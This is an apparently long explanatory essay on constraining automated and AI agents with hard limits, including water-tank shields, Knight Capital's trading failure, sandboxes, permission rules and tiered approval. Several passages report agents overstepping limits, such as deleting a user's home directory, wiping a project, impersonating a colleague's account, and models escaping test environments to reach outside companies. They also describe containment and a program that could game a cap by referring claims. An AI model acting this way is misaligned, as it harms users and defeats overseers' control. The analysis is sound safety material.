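They do know how fast water enters and leaves the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, depending on how much people use. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so its level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

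The worst case for overflow is that 2 litres flow in every second and nobody uses any water. The computer works backwards from a full tank:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 litres |
| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 (the program is about to open it) | 93 litres |

If the level is $L$ when the valve opens, the condition is

$$L + 3\times 2\leq 99,\quad\text{so}\quad L\leq 93.$$

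Above 93 litres, the shield removes "open" from the program's choices.

A cruder check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, because the level could reach at most 99 in that time. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and after the first of these the tank could contain 101 litres. No later check could prevent this without breaking the three-second rule.

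The same reasoning gives a lower limit. Closing the valve commits the system to three seconds without inflow, during which people could use 3 litres. The program may therefore close the valve only when the level is at least 4 litres.

Between 4 and 93 litres, the program can open or close the valve whenever the three-second rule allows. It might discover an odd filling pattern that saves a lot of energy, or it might learn nothing and waste energy, but the tank would not overflow in either case, so the engineers don't have to find out which strategy it has learned. The calculation involved a game with 602 states, and it would have been the same size however many adjustable numbers the learning program had.

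### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds for every learning program, provided the tank behaves as the model allows. If a burst regulator let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues state that the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model.

The shield also needs accurate information and working equipment. If the sensor shows 90 litres when the tank contains 95, the shield will let the valve open when this can cause an overflow. Rules about the valve don't help if it sticks. The system must also start in a state from which it can stay safe, and every action must pass through the shield.

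The guarantee covers only the written rule. The tank's rule doesn't mention temperature, so a program could keep the water at a safe level but let it go cold.

These assumptions are much easier to check than the inside of a large model. An engineer can measure the maximum inflow with a bucket and a stopwatch. It is far harder to list everything that could follow when a program sends an email or changes a patient's treatment, so the method is much less useful there.

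### Checks before an order leaves the broker

American stockbrokers whose orders go directly to an exchange or a similar trading system have to put limits of this kind on their own systems. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted this requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) says a broker's controls must be designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also be designed to reject orders that appear to be mistakes, such as those with an absurd price or size, or duplicates of orders the broker has already sent.

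The checks have to happen before the order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) shows why with an example. If a trading program malfunctions and places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and people take two minutes to notice, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule ended "naked" access, in which a customer's program sent orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer normally can't loosen a limit that its program keeps reaching.

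The SEC let brokers, who know their capital and customers, set their own limits. This was probably sensible, because a limit that would protect a small broker might shut down a large one within minutes. But a broker can formally comply by setting a limit too high to stop anything.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was already subject to the market access rule when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. The router split each customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. Its code still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had included a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to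 another part of the code and didn't retest the old function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function without its counter and kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete.

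The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

No human reviewer could have approved trades as fast as Knight's router made them, at nearly 1,500 a second. If a reviewer had spent 1.2 seconds on each trade, as Cigna's doctors did on each refusal, checking all 4 million would have taken 56 days without a break.

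Supervision didn't work either. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up when trading began, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, couldn't stop orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well.

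Two limits that Knight lacked would have done far better. The first would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a parent order of $n$ shares, let $x$ be the number of shares already traded and $y$ the number in child orders still waiting. The system would send a new child order for $k$ shares only if

$$x+y+k\leq n.$$

This check would have stopped the router from trading more shares than Knight's customers had ordered, whatever was wrong with its code. The old counter had done much the same job, but it was part of the router's own code, and a change to that code disabled it. The change would not have disabled a separate check on outgoing orders.

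The other missing limit was on the total. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that average rate, a connected limit would have stopped the orders after about a second. (This is only a rough figure, since the account also held other positions and the trades may not have built up evenly.)

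Stopping every order would have held up genuine orders from Knight's customers, but even an hour's stop would surely have cost much less than $460 million. Under either limit, the engineers would still have had to work out what was wrong, but they would have had time to do so while the router was doing no damage.

A limit on the total also doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of an error. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight took measures against that particular problem, but the SEC criticised it for never considering whether it could stop wrong orders in general. A tight limit on the desk's total position could have reduced the loss, and a similar limit on the whole firm could have contained the router's failure ten months later.

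Knight had one price limit, which kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price. It didn't cover orders for the opening auction that Knight had received before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the market access rule. The rule had required limits for more than a year, but Knight lacked the software to enforce them by rejecting orders. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists some common faults on its *Market Access Rule* page, including unreasonable capital thresholds and price checks that leave out certain types of order.

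### A boundary around a software agent

A coding agent works much more slowly than Knight's router, but its user still faces more prompts than she can properly review. Anthropic has therefore tried to enforce boundaries on what its agents can reach instead of watching each action, an approach it describes as "we supervise what it's able to do". It notes that any probabilistic defence, including the automated reviewer in auto mode, will sometimes miss something.

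The usual boundary is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox the company added to Claude Code in October 2025. The operating system enforces the restrictions, which also apply to any script or program that the agent's command starts. This solves much of the problem with setup.py, where the user couldn't tell from the file's name what it would do. Whatever the code is for, the operating system blocks it from changing files outside the project folder.

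Commands in the sandbox can read and change files in the project folder but can't change files elsewhere. They can reach the internet only through a small program outside the sandbox, which checks whether each site is on the approved list. If the agent tries to contact a new site, the user decides whether to permit it.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both network access and file access. An agent with free network access could send a stolen login key to an attacker, and an agent that could change any file could tamper with the system to gain network access. With the sandbox, the malicious build component in Zhong and colleagues' example might still read the developer's private key, but it couldn't send the key directly to an unapproved site.

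In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, which would cut 60 prompts in a session to about 10. Fewer prompts could also improve the quality of review, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session than early on. But they missed most of them even early on, so most of the protection has to come from the sandbox itself.

The 84 per cent figure also measures convenience rather than safety. It shows how often the agent's ordinary work stays inside the boundary at a company that designed the boundary and knows how to set it up. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of the harm agents did with and without the sandbox. It bases its argument for safety on how the sandbox works, which is reasonable if the operating system enforces the restrictions correctly.

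The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers also keeps the user's login details for the code repository outside the sandbox, so the agent never receives them and can't misuse them. When the agent tries to upload its changes, a separate program checks that they are going to the right branch (a line of work within the project) before adding the real login details.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise some of its designs.

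### Rules that allow, ask or deny

A sandbox draws one boundary around everything the agent runs. Permission rules are finer, because they can depend on the tool the agent wants to use and on the arguments, meaning the details it supplies, such as a file name or a recipient. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend checking them in a fixed order. The harness first blocks anything that matches a deny rule. It then runs anything that matches an allow rule, and sends whatever is left to a person:

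$$\text{result}(a)=\begin{cases}\text{block} & \text{if } a\in D\\ \text{run} & \text{if } a\in P \text{ and } a\notin D\\ \text{ask} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A developer might permit all commands for git, a program that keeps the history of a project's code, but deny forced pushes, which can overwrite the history that her colleagues share:

| The agent proposes to | Matching rules | Result |
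|---|---|---|
| Record its changes in git | Allow git commands | The command runs |
| Force a push over the shared history | Allow git commands; deny forced pushes | The harness blocks it |
| Email a file to a new address | None | The harness asks her |

The harness checks deny rules first, so she can write a broad permission and then add exceptions to it. If it checked the allow rules first, the forced push would run, because it is also a git command.

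In the last row, a person decides the case nobody thought of, whereas an allow-list would block the email and a deny-list would send it. This is useful while she is at her desk. If the agent works overnight, it has to treat "ask" as "no" or wait until morning.

Rules like these are already common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries such as folders or network access, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. They take this as evidence that people remain essential to security. Much of people's work has shifted from approving each action to setting boundaries and rules before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions, although the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does something close to this.

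They prefer explicit rules because a computer can check them without guessing. If a rule permits reading anything in the project folder, the harness only has to check whether the file is in that folder. If a model instead has to judge whether an agent fixing a website needs to read the computer's list of user accounts, it has to guess what the user would want, and an attacker can try to influence that guess.

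Some of the rules in these products can't be enforced in this way. Wang and colleagues point out that many products let users write policies in plain English, in a file that the agent reads. The agent's model then interprets the policy and decides whether to follow it, which they compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. Such a file may well improve the agent's behaviour, but it isn't an action limit.

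Writing enforceable rules is difficult for people who aren't programmers, and models can only partly do it for them. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model generated about 71 per cent of the necessary rules. At that rate, if a task needed 100 prohibitions, the agent would be free to do about 29 things it should not. A missing rule would be less serious in an allow-list, where it would lead to an unnecessary block or an extra question.

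Because any single list may have gaps, Huang and Zhou recommend nesting limits. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections the agent can use, a rate limit controls how often it can call outside services, and a spending cap covers the whole task. If the agent found an unexpected way to spend money through a permitted service, the cap would still limit the total. The outer limits can be crude, like the $2 million limit that Knight failed to connect, because they are needed only when the finer ones miss something.

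Huang and Zhou say the central challenge is finding the tightest boundary that still lets the agent do its job. In practice, users often set the boundary by accident. An agent asks to do something, the user clicks "always allow" so she can keep working, and the permission remains long after the task is finished. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow these permissions later. A simple improvement would be to have each permission expire when its task ends, though users would then have to answer a few more prompts.

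## Where limits written in advance fail

The insurer's payment system keeps its program's payments below $200,000 a day, whatever the program concludes. But someone had to choose that figure, decide which payments count towards it, and connect it to the system that sends the money. Staff also have to resist raising it the first time it blocks a payment they want to make. A limit can fail at any of these points, even if the algorithm it constrains does nothing unusual.

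### Vehicles, vases and foresight

People write limits with particular cases in mind, and other cases arise later. In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In the passage reprinted in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, Hart wrote that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Philosophers of law call this feature of general words open texture.

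Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, thought a rule could fail even in its core, the cases its words plainly cover. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because people can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. In it, a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger whose train is late nods off on a bench. He is certainly asleep, so he breaks the rule, although he isn't doing what it was meant to prevent.

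A judge can sometimes put the purpose of a rule before its wording. In 1889 a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the state's law on wills, read literally, gave him the property. A payment system can't do that, so someone has to settle every doubtful case beforehand with a definition, which will give the wrong result in some of them. If a park's automatic gate treats anything with an engine as a vehicle, it will keep out an ambulance and let in a horse and cart.

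Schauer still defends precise rules, arguing that clear language can often guide and constrain people and that this is sometimes desirable. The case for precision is probably stronger with machines, because an attacker can try to mislead a system that has to guess what a person wants, as Wang and colleagues argue about agents.

Telling a machine what to achieve raises a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every situation. Economists have long considered such contracts practically impossible, because people can't think of everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of the facts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens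 if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned its route in an empty room, so when somebody puts a vase in the way, it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid per box would walk round it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom supply what it leaves out, and she knows she might have to pay for the breakage or lose her job.

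The reply is that a limit only has to exclude harmful actions, while an objective has to cover everything that matters. An engineer could limit how hard the robot may push against anything without foreseeing why it might head for the vase. This would protect the vase and also things nobody had thought of, such as a cat.

Limits on actions are much easier to write in advance when every harm has to pass through a few channels, such as payments from one account or water through one valve. They help less when the same action can be harmful or harmless depending on the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about a vase in a robot's way if the boxes it was carrying contained equipment for trauma patients. A limit on pushing would then delay the equipment. Limits also help little with an agent that can run any code, because listing its harmful actions would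 be almost as hard as listing its possible bad ideas.

### Permitted steps, forbidden results

Limits can allow each step an agent takes and still fail to stop the result they were meant to prevent. Suppose an agent handles a company's payroll and answers its email. It is allowed to read the salary file and to email people outside the company, but the company doesn't want it to send them salary data.

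A rule about single actions can't forbid a sequence of actions while permitting each action in it. If the rule permits reading the salary file and permits emailing outsiders, it also permits doing one after the other. The company could prevent the combination only by forbidding one of the two actions, and the agent would then be unable to do half its job.

A rule about the whole history needs a record $m$ of what has happened so far. After each action $a_t$, something outside the agent updates the record, and the record determines what the agent may do next:

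$$m_{t+1}=g(m_t,a_t),\qquad a_t\in A(m_t).$$

For the insurer's daily cap, $m$ is the running total. For the payroll agent, $m$ could record whether the agent has opened the salary file. Once it has, $A(m)$ no longer includes emailing outsiders.

That rule is safe but too broad, because reading the salary file once in the morning would stop the agent from answering any customer for the rest of the day. A narrower rule would block only messages that contain salary data, but the record would then have to track that data through every file the agent writes, as Hossain and colleagues' ledger does with the invoices.

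The record must also cover every route to the result. If the agent can pass the salaries to a second agent with its own blank record, or if the record resets overnight, the email can still go out. Someone still has to foresee which combinations are harmful. With 100 permitted actions, there are 10,000 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and a million sequences of three.

Another approach is to let the agent act and have the user review the combined result before it becomes final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts or discards the changes. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job,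 but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. Agents completed 99 per cent of 112 routine tasks, as many as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often.

This works for changes to files because the file system can hold them back. It can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS has to block access to secrets beforehand or ask the user. The user still has to recognise a bad change in the final review.

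### What the system records

A limit applies to what the system records, which may differ from what happens. The insurer's program can't refuse claims, but it can refer them to the nurse. If her queue is four months long, a patient who needs treatment this month is no better off than if the program had refused the claim, but the insurer's records would show no refusals.

A learning program could make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' work on what happens when only part of a job is easy to measure. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, for example, they may persuade customers to have repairs they don't need. Similarly, a program that earns rewards for keeping payments down, and can't refuse claims, might learn to refer nearly all of them, which would keep it within its limit but leave patients waiting.

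Coding agents are often restricted by filters that check the text of a command instead of its effect. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files and found this problem in 52 of them. A filter meant to prevent deletion has to recognise the usual command, `rm`, and also `unlink`, a variant of `find`, a function in Python and many other ways of deleting a file. A command can also do something different from what its text suggests. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the operating system treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory.

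Describing actions by their consequences doesn't fully solve the problem. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the description of each tool an agent can use and labels what the tool does, such as spending money or deleting something. A user could then write one rule, such as "never delete", for many services. In a simulation of such rules, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and it stopped 4 per cent of the others. When it referred doubtful cases to the user instead, it still failed to stop 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and it stopped 7 per cent of the others. Yan tested ordinary tool descriptions, not ones written to deceive the model, and concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

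The best way to handle the measurement problem is to put the check as close as possible to the harm. YoloFS applies its rules to the file itself, so a ban on reading a login key holds whichever command the agent uses. The insurer could limit how long a claim may wait as well as what the program may do with it. But for some harms there is nothing suitable to measure. For example, no system records whether a letter about a debt terrified the person who opened it.

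### Barriers that weren't there

Nothing enforces a written instruction to an agent, even though it can look like a limit. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the model failed to follow the user's explicit instructions, sometimes by ignoring them. In 28 of the reports, the harness had shortened a long session to make room and dropped the instructions from the text the model was working from, so the model could no longer follow them.

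People can also believe that a barrier exists when it doesn't. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the connection open and that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

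These failures call for different precautions. Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier, and someone could have discovered this by trying to open a website from inside the test environment. That check takes a minute, though staff would have to repeat it whenever the configuration changed. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose barrier had a flaw that nobody knew about. A second barrier might have helped in that case, as might monitoring that raised an alarm as soon as a model contacted an outside system.

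### The rules people write for themselves

With personal assistants, the users often decide what the limits are. Yan's experiment in August 2026, with 113 participants in all, also tested whether the rules they write protect them. Besides the people who approved every action in the simulated day (18 actions, seven of them overreach) and those who saw only what a model referred to them, a third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. (Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but none of those was overreach.)

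| How the system handled permissions | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own standing rules applied | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, 97 of 245 actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writers and the group with model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

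Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the user's decision until the action comes up, and by then users often said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Participants with standing rules also approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions the system asked them about, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve every action. This may be partly because the more cautious participants had chosen "never" for some kinds of action, so the system didn't ask them about those. But that can't fully explain the difference, since 60 per cent of all overreaching actions in this group ran, even when the total includes those the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had already written rules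 felt that they had dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

Yan also asked participants beforehand how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. For 56 overreach actions, the participant had answered "never" to the matching question but had then written an "ask" rule. Participants approved 24 of these actions when prompted. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but their earlier answers would have protected them better than their decisions at the prompts did.

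The experiment therefore tests the rules people write, not firm limits as such. When participants did write a firm limit, it worked, and "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreach actions they covered. The clearest missed opportunity was private information. Both actions of this kind were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without costing the user anything, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had done so and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 133 of the 245 overreach actions, or 54 per cent, about as many as the group with model review. (Of course, the participants couldn't know in advance that the assistant would have no good reason to read their messages.)

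In the other categories, "never" would also have blocked things the user wanted. The assistant had to book a $35 ride to the airport, but it also tried to buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. A cap on each payment couldn't allow the ride and block the other two, because the ride cost the most. A total cap of $35 would have worked if the assistant had booked the ride first. But in one of the two sequences Yan used, the insurance came before the ride, so the same cap could have allowed the insurance and then blocked the ride. A rule naming the ride company would have worked in either order, but participants could only write rules for whole categories.

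The study's other weaknesses include small groups and a simulated day that participants typically finished in about 11 minutes, with no money or data at risk. Yan also recruited some people later and assigned all of them to the group with standing rules, so they may have differed from the randomly assigned participants. Excluding them leaves only 16 people with standing rules and slightly widens the gap between that group and the people who approved every action, to 25 points. The late recruitment therefore probably didn't produce the result, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

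Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys might not notice that its users' rules were protecting them badly. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them before they choose it. The assistant could also suggest narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one person. An employer or a manufacturer could make "never" the default for private information, so that users would have to deliberately relax it.

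### Limits that people loosen

If everyone in Yan's experiment had chosen "never" for all four kinds of action, the rules would have blocked all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport and the reply to a dinner invitation. Hardly anybody would keep using an assistant under those rules, and most people would loosen them long before giving up on it.

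Some developers already write permission rules that limit very little. Of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written a rule that let some shell commands run unprompted, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported how broad those rules were. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command at all. Another 43 per cent allowed all commands for a program such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice. If these are all shares of the same active users, as they appear to be, then nearly everyone who had written such a rule had removed most of the limit. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

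These figures show that many users will remove a limit if they can, but not how much harm the broad rules caused.

Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked software tests, project builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails inside the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside, and after enough of these offers, users may switch the sandbox off altogether. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

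A stricter limit can therefore give less protection overall. Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that a limit stops while it is switched on, and $w$ the share of users who switch it off. If those users lose all its protection and their agents attempt as much harm as anyone else's, the share of harmful actions that it stops across all users is

$$(1-w)\,c.$$

Suppose a strict limit stops 95 per cent of harmful actions when it is on, but half the users switch it off. It then stops 47.5 per cent overall. A looser limit that stops 80 per cent when it is on, and that 90 per cent of users keep on, stops 72 per cent overall.

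One reply is that the person a limit inconveniences shouldn't be able to remove it. A stockbroker's customer generally can't raise the limits on her own orders, and an employer can lock the settings of its developers' agents. This reduces $w$, but the useful work that the limit blocks still has to get done. If nobody will grant a sensible exception, a developer with a deadline may run the agent on her own laptop, where the employer's limit doesn't apply.

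Making small exceptions easy would help more, because people then wouldn't need large ones. When an agent first tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS can ask the user about that file and remember the answer. She can then widen the limit by one file instead of switching it off. But each question is another prompt, and too many could bring back approval fatigue.

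## Which decisions can be left to limits and which need a person

Asking the user about every unfamiliar file keeps a limit strict, but it can also tire her until she approves whatever she is asked. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions need a person's approval and which can be left to a limit.

### What a reviewer adds to a limit

Suppose a limit is already in place. Let $q$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $k$ the share of those that the limit stops, $r$ the share of the remaining damage that someone can undo, and $D$ the average damage a harmful action does. A person who also reviews every action, and misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, prevents on average

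$$q(1-k)(1-m)(1-r)D$$

of damage per action. If that is less than the review costs, counting the delay and the good actions she blocks, the limit can replace her.

If 2 per cent of actions are harmful, each harmful action does $500 of damage, and a reviewer catches half of them, her review saves an average of $5 per action when there is no limit and no way to undo the damage. If a limit stops 90 per cent of the harmful actions and staff can undo 80 per cent of the remaining damage, her review saves 10 cents per action. Each review takes half a minute, which costs 25 cents at $30 an hour, so it is worth the money only in the first case.

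So a limit can replace authorisation when:

- people can list the harmful actions, or at least the safe ones
- the system can detect a forbidden action before it takes effect
- someone can undo what slips through
- nobody has a claim to an individual judgement.

A good list and timely detection make $k$ large, and a way to undo mistakes makes $r$ large. The formula counts only bad outcomes, so it leaves out the claim to an individual judgement, which a person can have even when the outcome is correct.

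A program that sets prices in an online shop can meet all four conditions. The shop can forbid discounts above 30 per cent, check each price before customers see it, and correct a bad one the next morning. Customers have no claim to have a person decide the price.

Undoing an action is often harder than it sounds, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. (A language model classified the failures, so the counts are approximate.) One agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.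 Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back, and nobody can unsend a message that a colleague has read.

### A refusal that stays within every limit

At present only a DWP employee can refuse an advance of Universal Credit. Suppose the department let its program refuse requests too, but at most 50 a day, only when it calculates a 99 per cent probability of fraud, and never when the applicant has children. Anyone it wrongly refused would get the money within a week, with compensation. The department would then have listed the harm, could check each refusal before it took effect, and could repair most of the damage.

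If an applicant asks why the program refused her, the answer is that her details resembled those of past fraudsters and the program hadn't yet reached its limit of 50 refusals. Neither reason is a judgement about whether she has done anything wrong. Tighter limits would reduce the number of people who get this answer, but wouldn't make it any better for those who do.

Some refusals seem to require no judgement. If a 50-year-old applies for a pension that starts at 66, a program can refuse her by checking her date of birth, and a clerk would add nothing. But she still has a claim to be heard if the department has recorded the wrong date, and limits on what the program may do don't give her a hearing. The applicant suspected of fraud has a stronger claim, because a person could interpret the evidence about her in more than one way. If her rent is due this week, she also needs the hearing before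 the refusal.

Decisions to grant an application are different, since few people want a hearing before they receive what they asked for. Taxpayers have an interest in preventing wrongful payments, but a cap on total payments can protect most of that interest.

### Run, forbid or ask

An organisation doesn't have to choose one method for everything a program does. In tiered approval, it sorts actions by what could go wrong. Huang and Zhou, whose order of deny rules, allow rules and questions is one way to enforce the tiers, suggest classifying each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do. A company might sort the actions of an accounting agent like this:

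| The agent proposes to | Can staff undo it? | Possible damage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an invoice | Yes | Small | It runs |
| Pay a regular supplier up to $500 | Usually | Small | It runs, within a daily cap |
| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | Large | A person decides |
| Delete the accounts and their backups | No | Very large | The system blocks it |

Staff can't easily undo either of the last two actions, but the company sometimes needs to pay a new supplier and never needs to destroy its accounts. An action should go to a person for approval only if approving it could be the right decision.

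Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. It can be easier to change the action than the category. If the system holds each outgoing payment for an hour so that staff can cancel it, some payments can move from "ask" to "run". This helps only if a person or program checks for mistakes during that hour.

Tiers cut the number of questions, but the person who answers the rest may still approve a dangerous action. Most of Anthropic's testers did so even early in a session.

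### Sending a person the doubtful cases

An insurer with 1,000 requests for the same treatment could send a person the ones that its program is likely to get wrong, since sorting by type of action wouldn't separate them. In machine learning this is called learning to defer, because a model learns from past cases when to leave the decision to someone else.

For a case $x$, let $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{person}}(x)$ be the probabilities that the model and the person would decide correctly, and let $c$ be the cost of a review as a share of the cost of an error. The rule is to send the case to the person if

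$$p_{\text{person}}(x)-p_{\text{model}}(x)>c.$$

Suppose a reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of case, and $c$ is 0.05:

| Cases | Model is right | Model's errors | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 clear | 98% | 14 | 70 |
| 200 fairly clear | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| 100 doubtful | 60% | 40 | 10 |

Only the doubtful cases pass the test, since $0.90-0.60$ is more than 0.05. The model alone would make 74 errors and the reviewer alone would make 100, but the total falls to 44 if she decides only the doubtful cases and the model decides the rest.

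But the cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for her. If she were right on only 55 per cent of the doubtful ones, sending them to her would add five errors. A simpler method does not use her accuracy to choose individual cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets two thresholds on the model's score. The system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. The paper's simulations show diminishing returns from moving the thresholds further apart, which sends her more cases but barely improves accuracy. The method also lets the program reject people on its own, and the refused applicant would have reason to object to that.

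Either method works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, the system had to establish whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then tested it on cases they hadn't used to choose it.

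GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach the same target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent. In 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, a difference that a buyer could not see from the accuracy figures alone.

These shares depend on what Chatrath and colleagues assume about the reviewers. If reviewers made no mistakes, checking 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases at random would already raise accuracy to about 83 per cent. The reported share must therefore allow for reviewers' mistakes, the margin a statistical test requires, or both. A hospital with better or worse clinicians would need to review a different share of cases.

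### Checking a sample

In the example of 1,000 requests, 14 errors are among the clear cases, which never reach the reviewer. An insurer can find errors like these by having someone check a random sample of all requests, including those no rule has flagged.

The sample has to be large if errors are rare. When a share $q$ of decisions is wrong, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one wrong decision with probability

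$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

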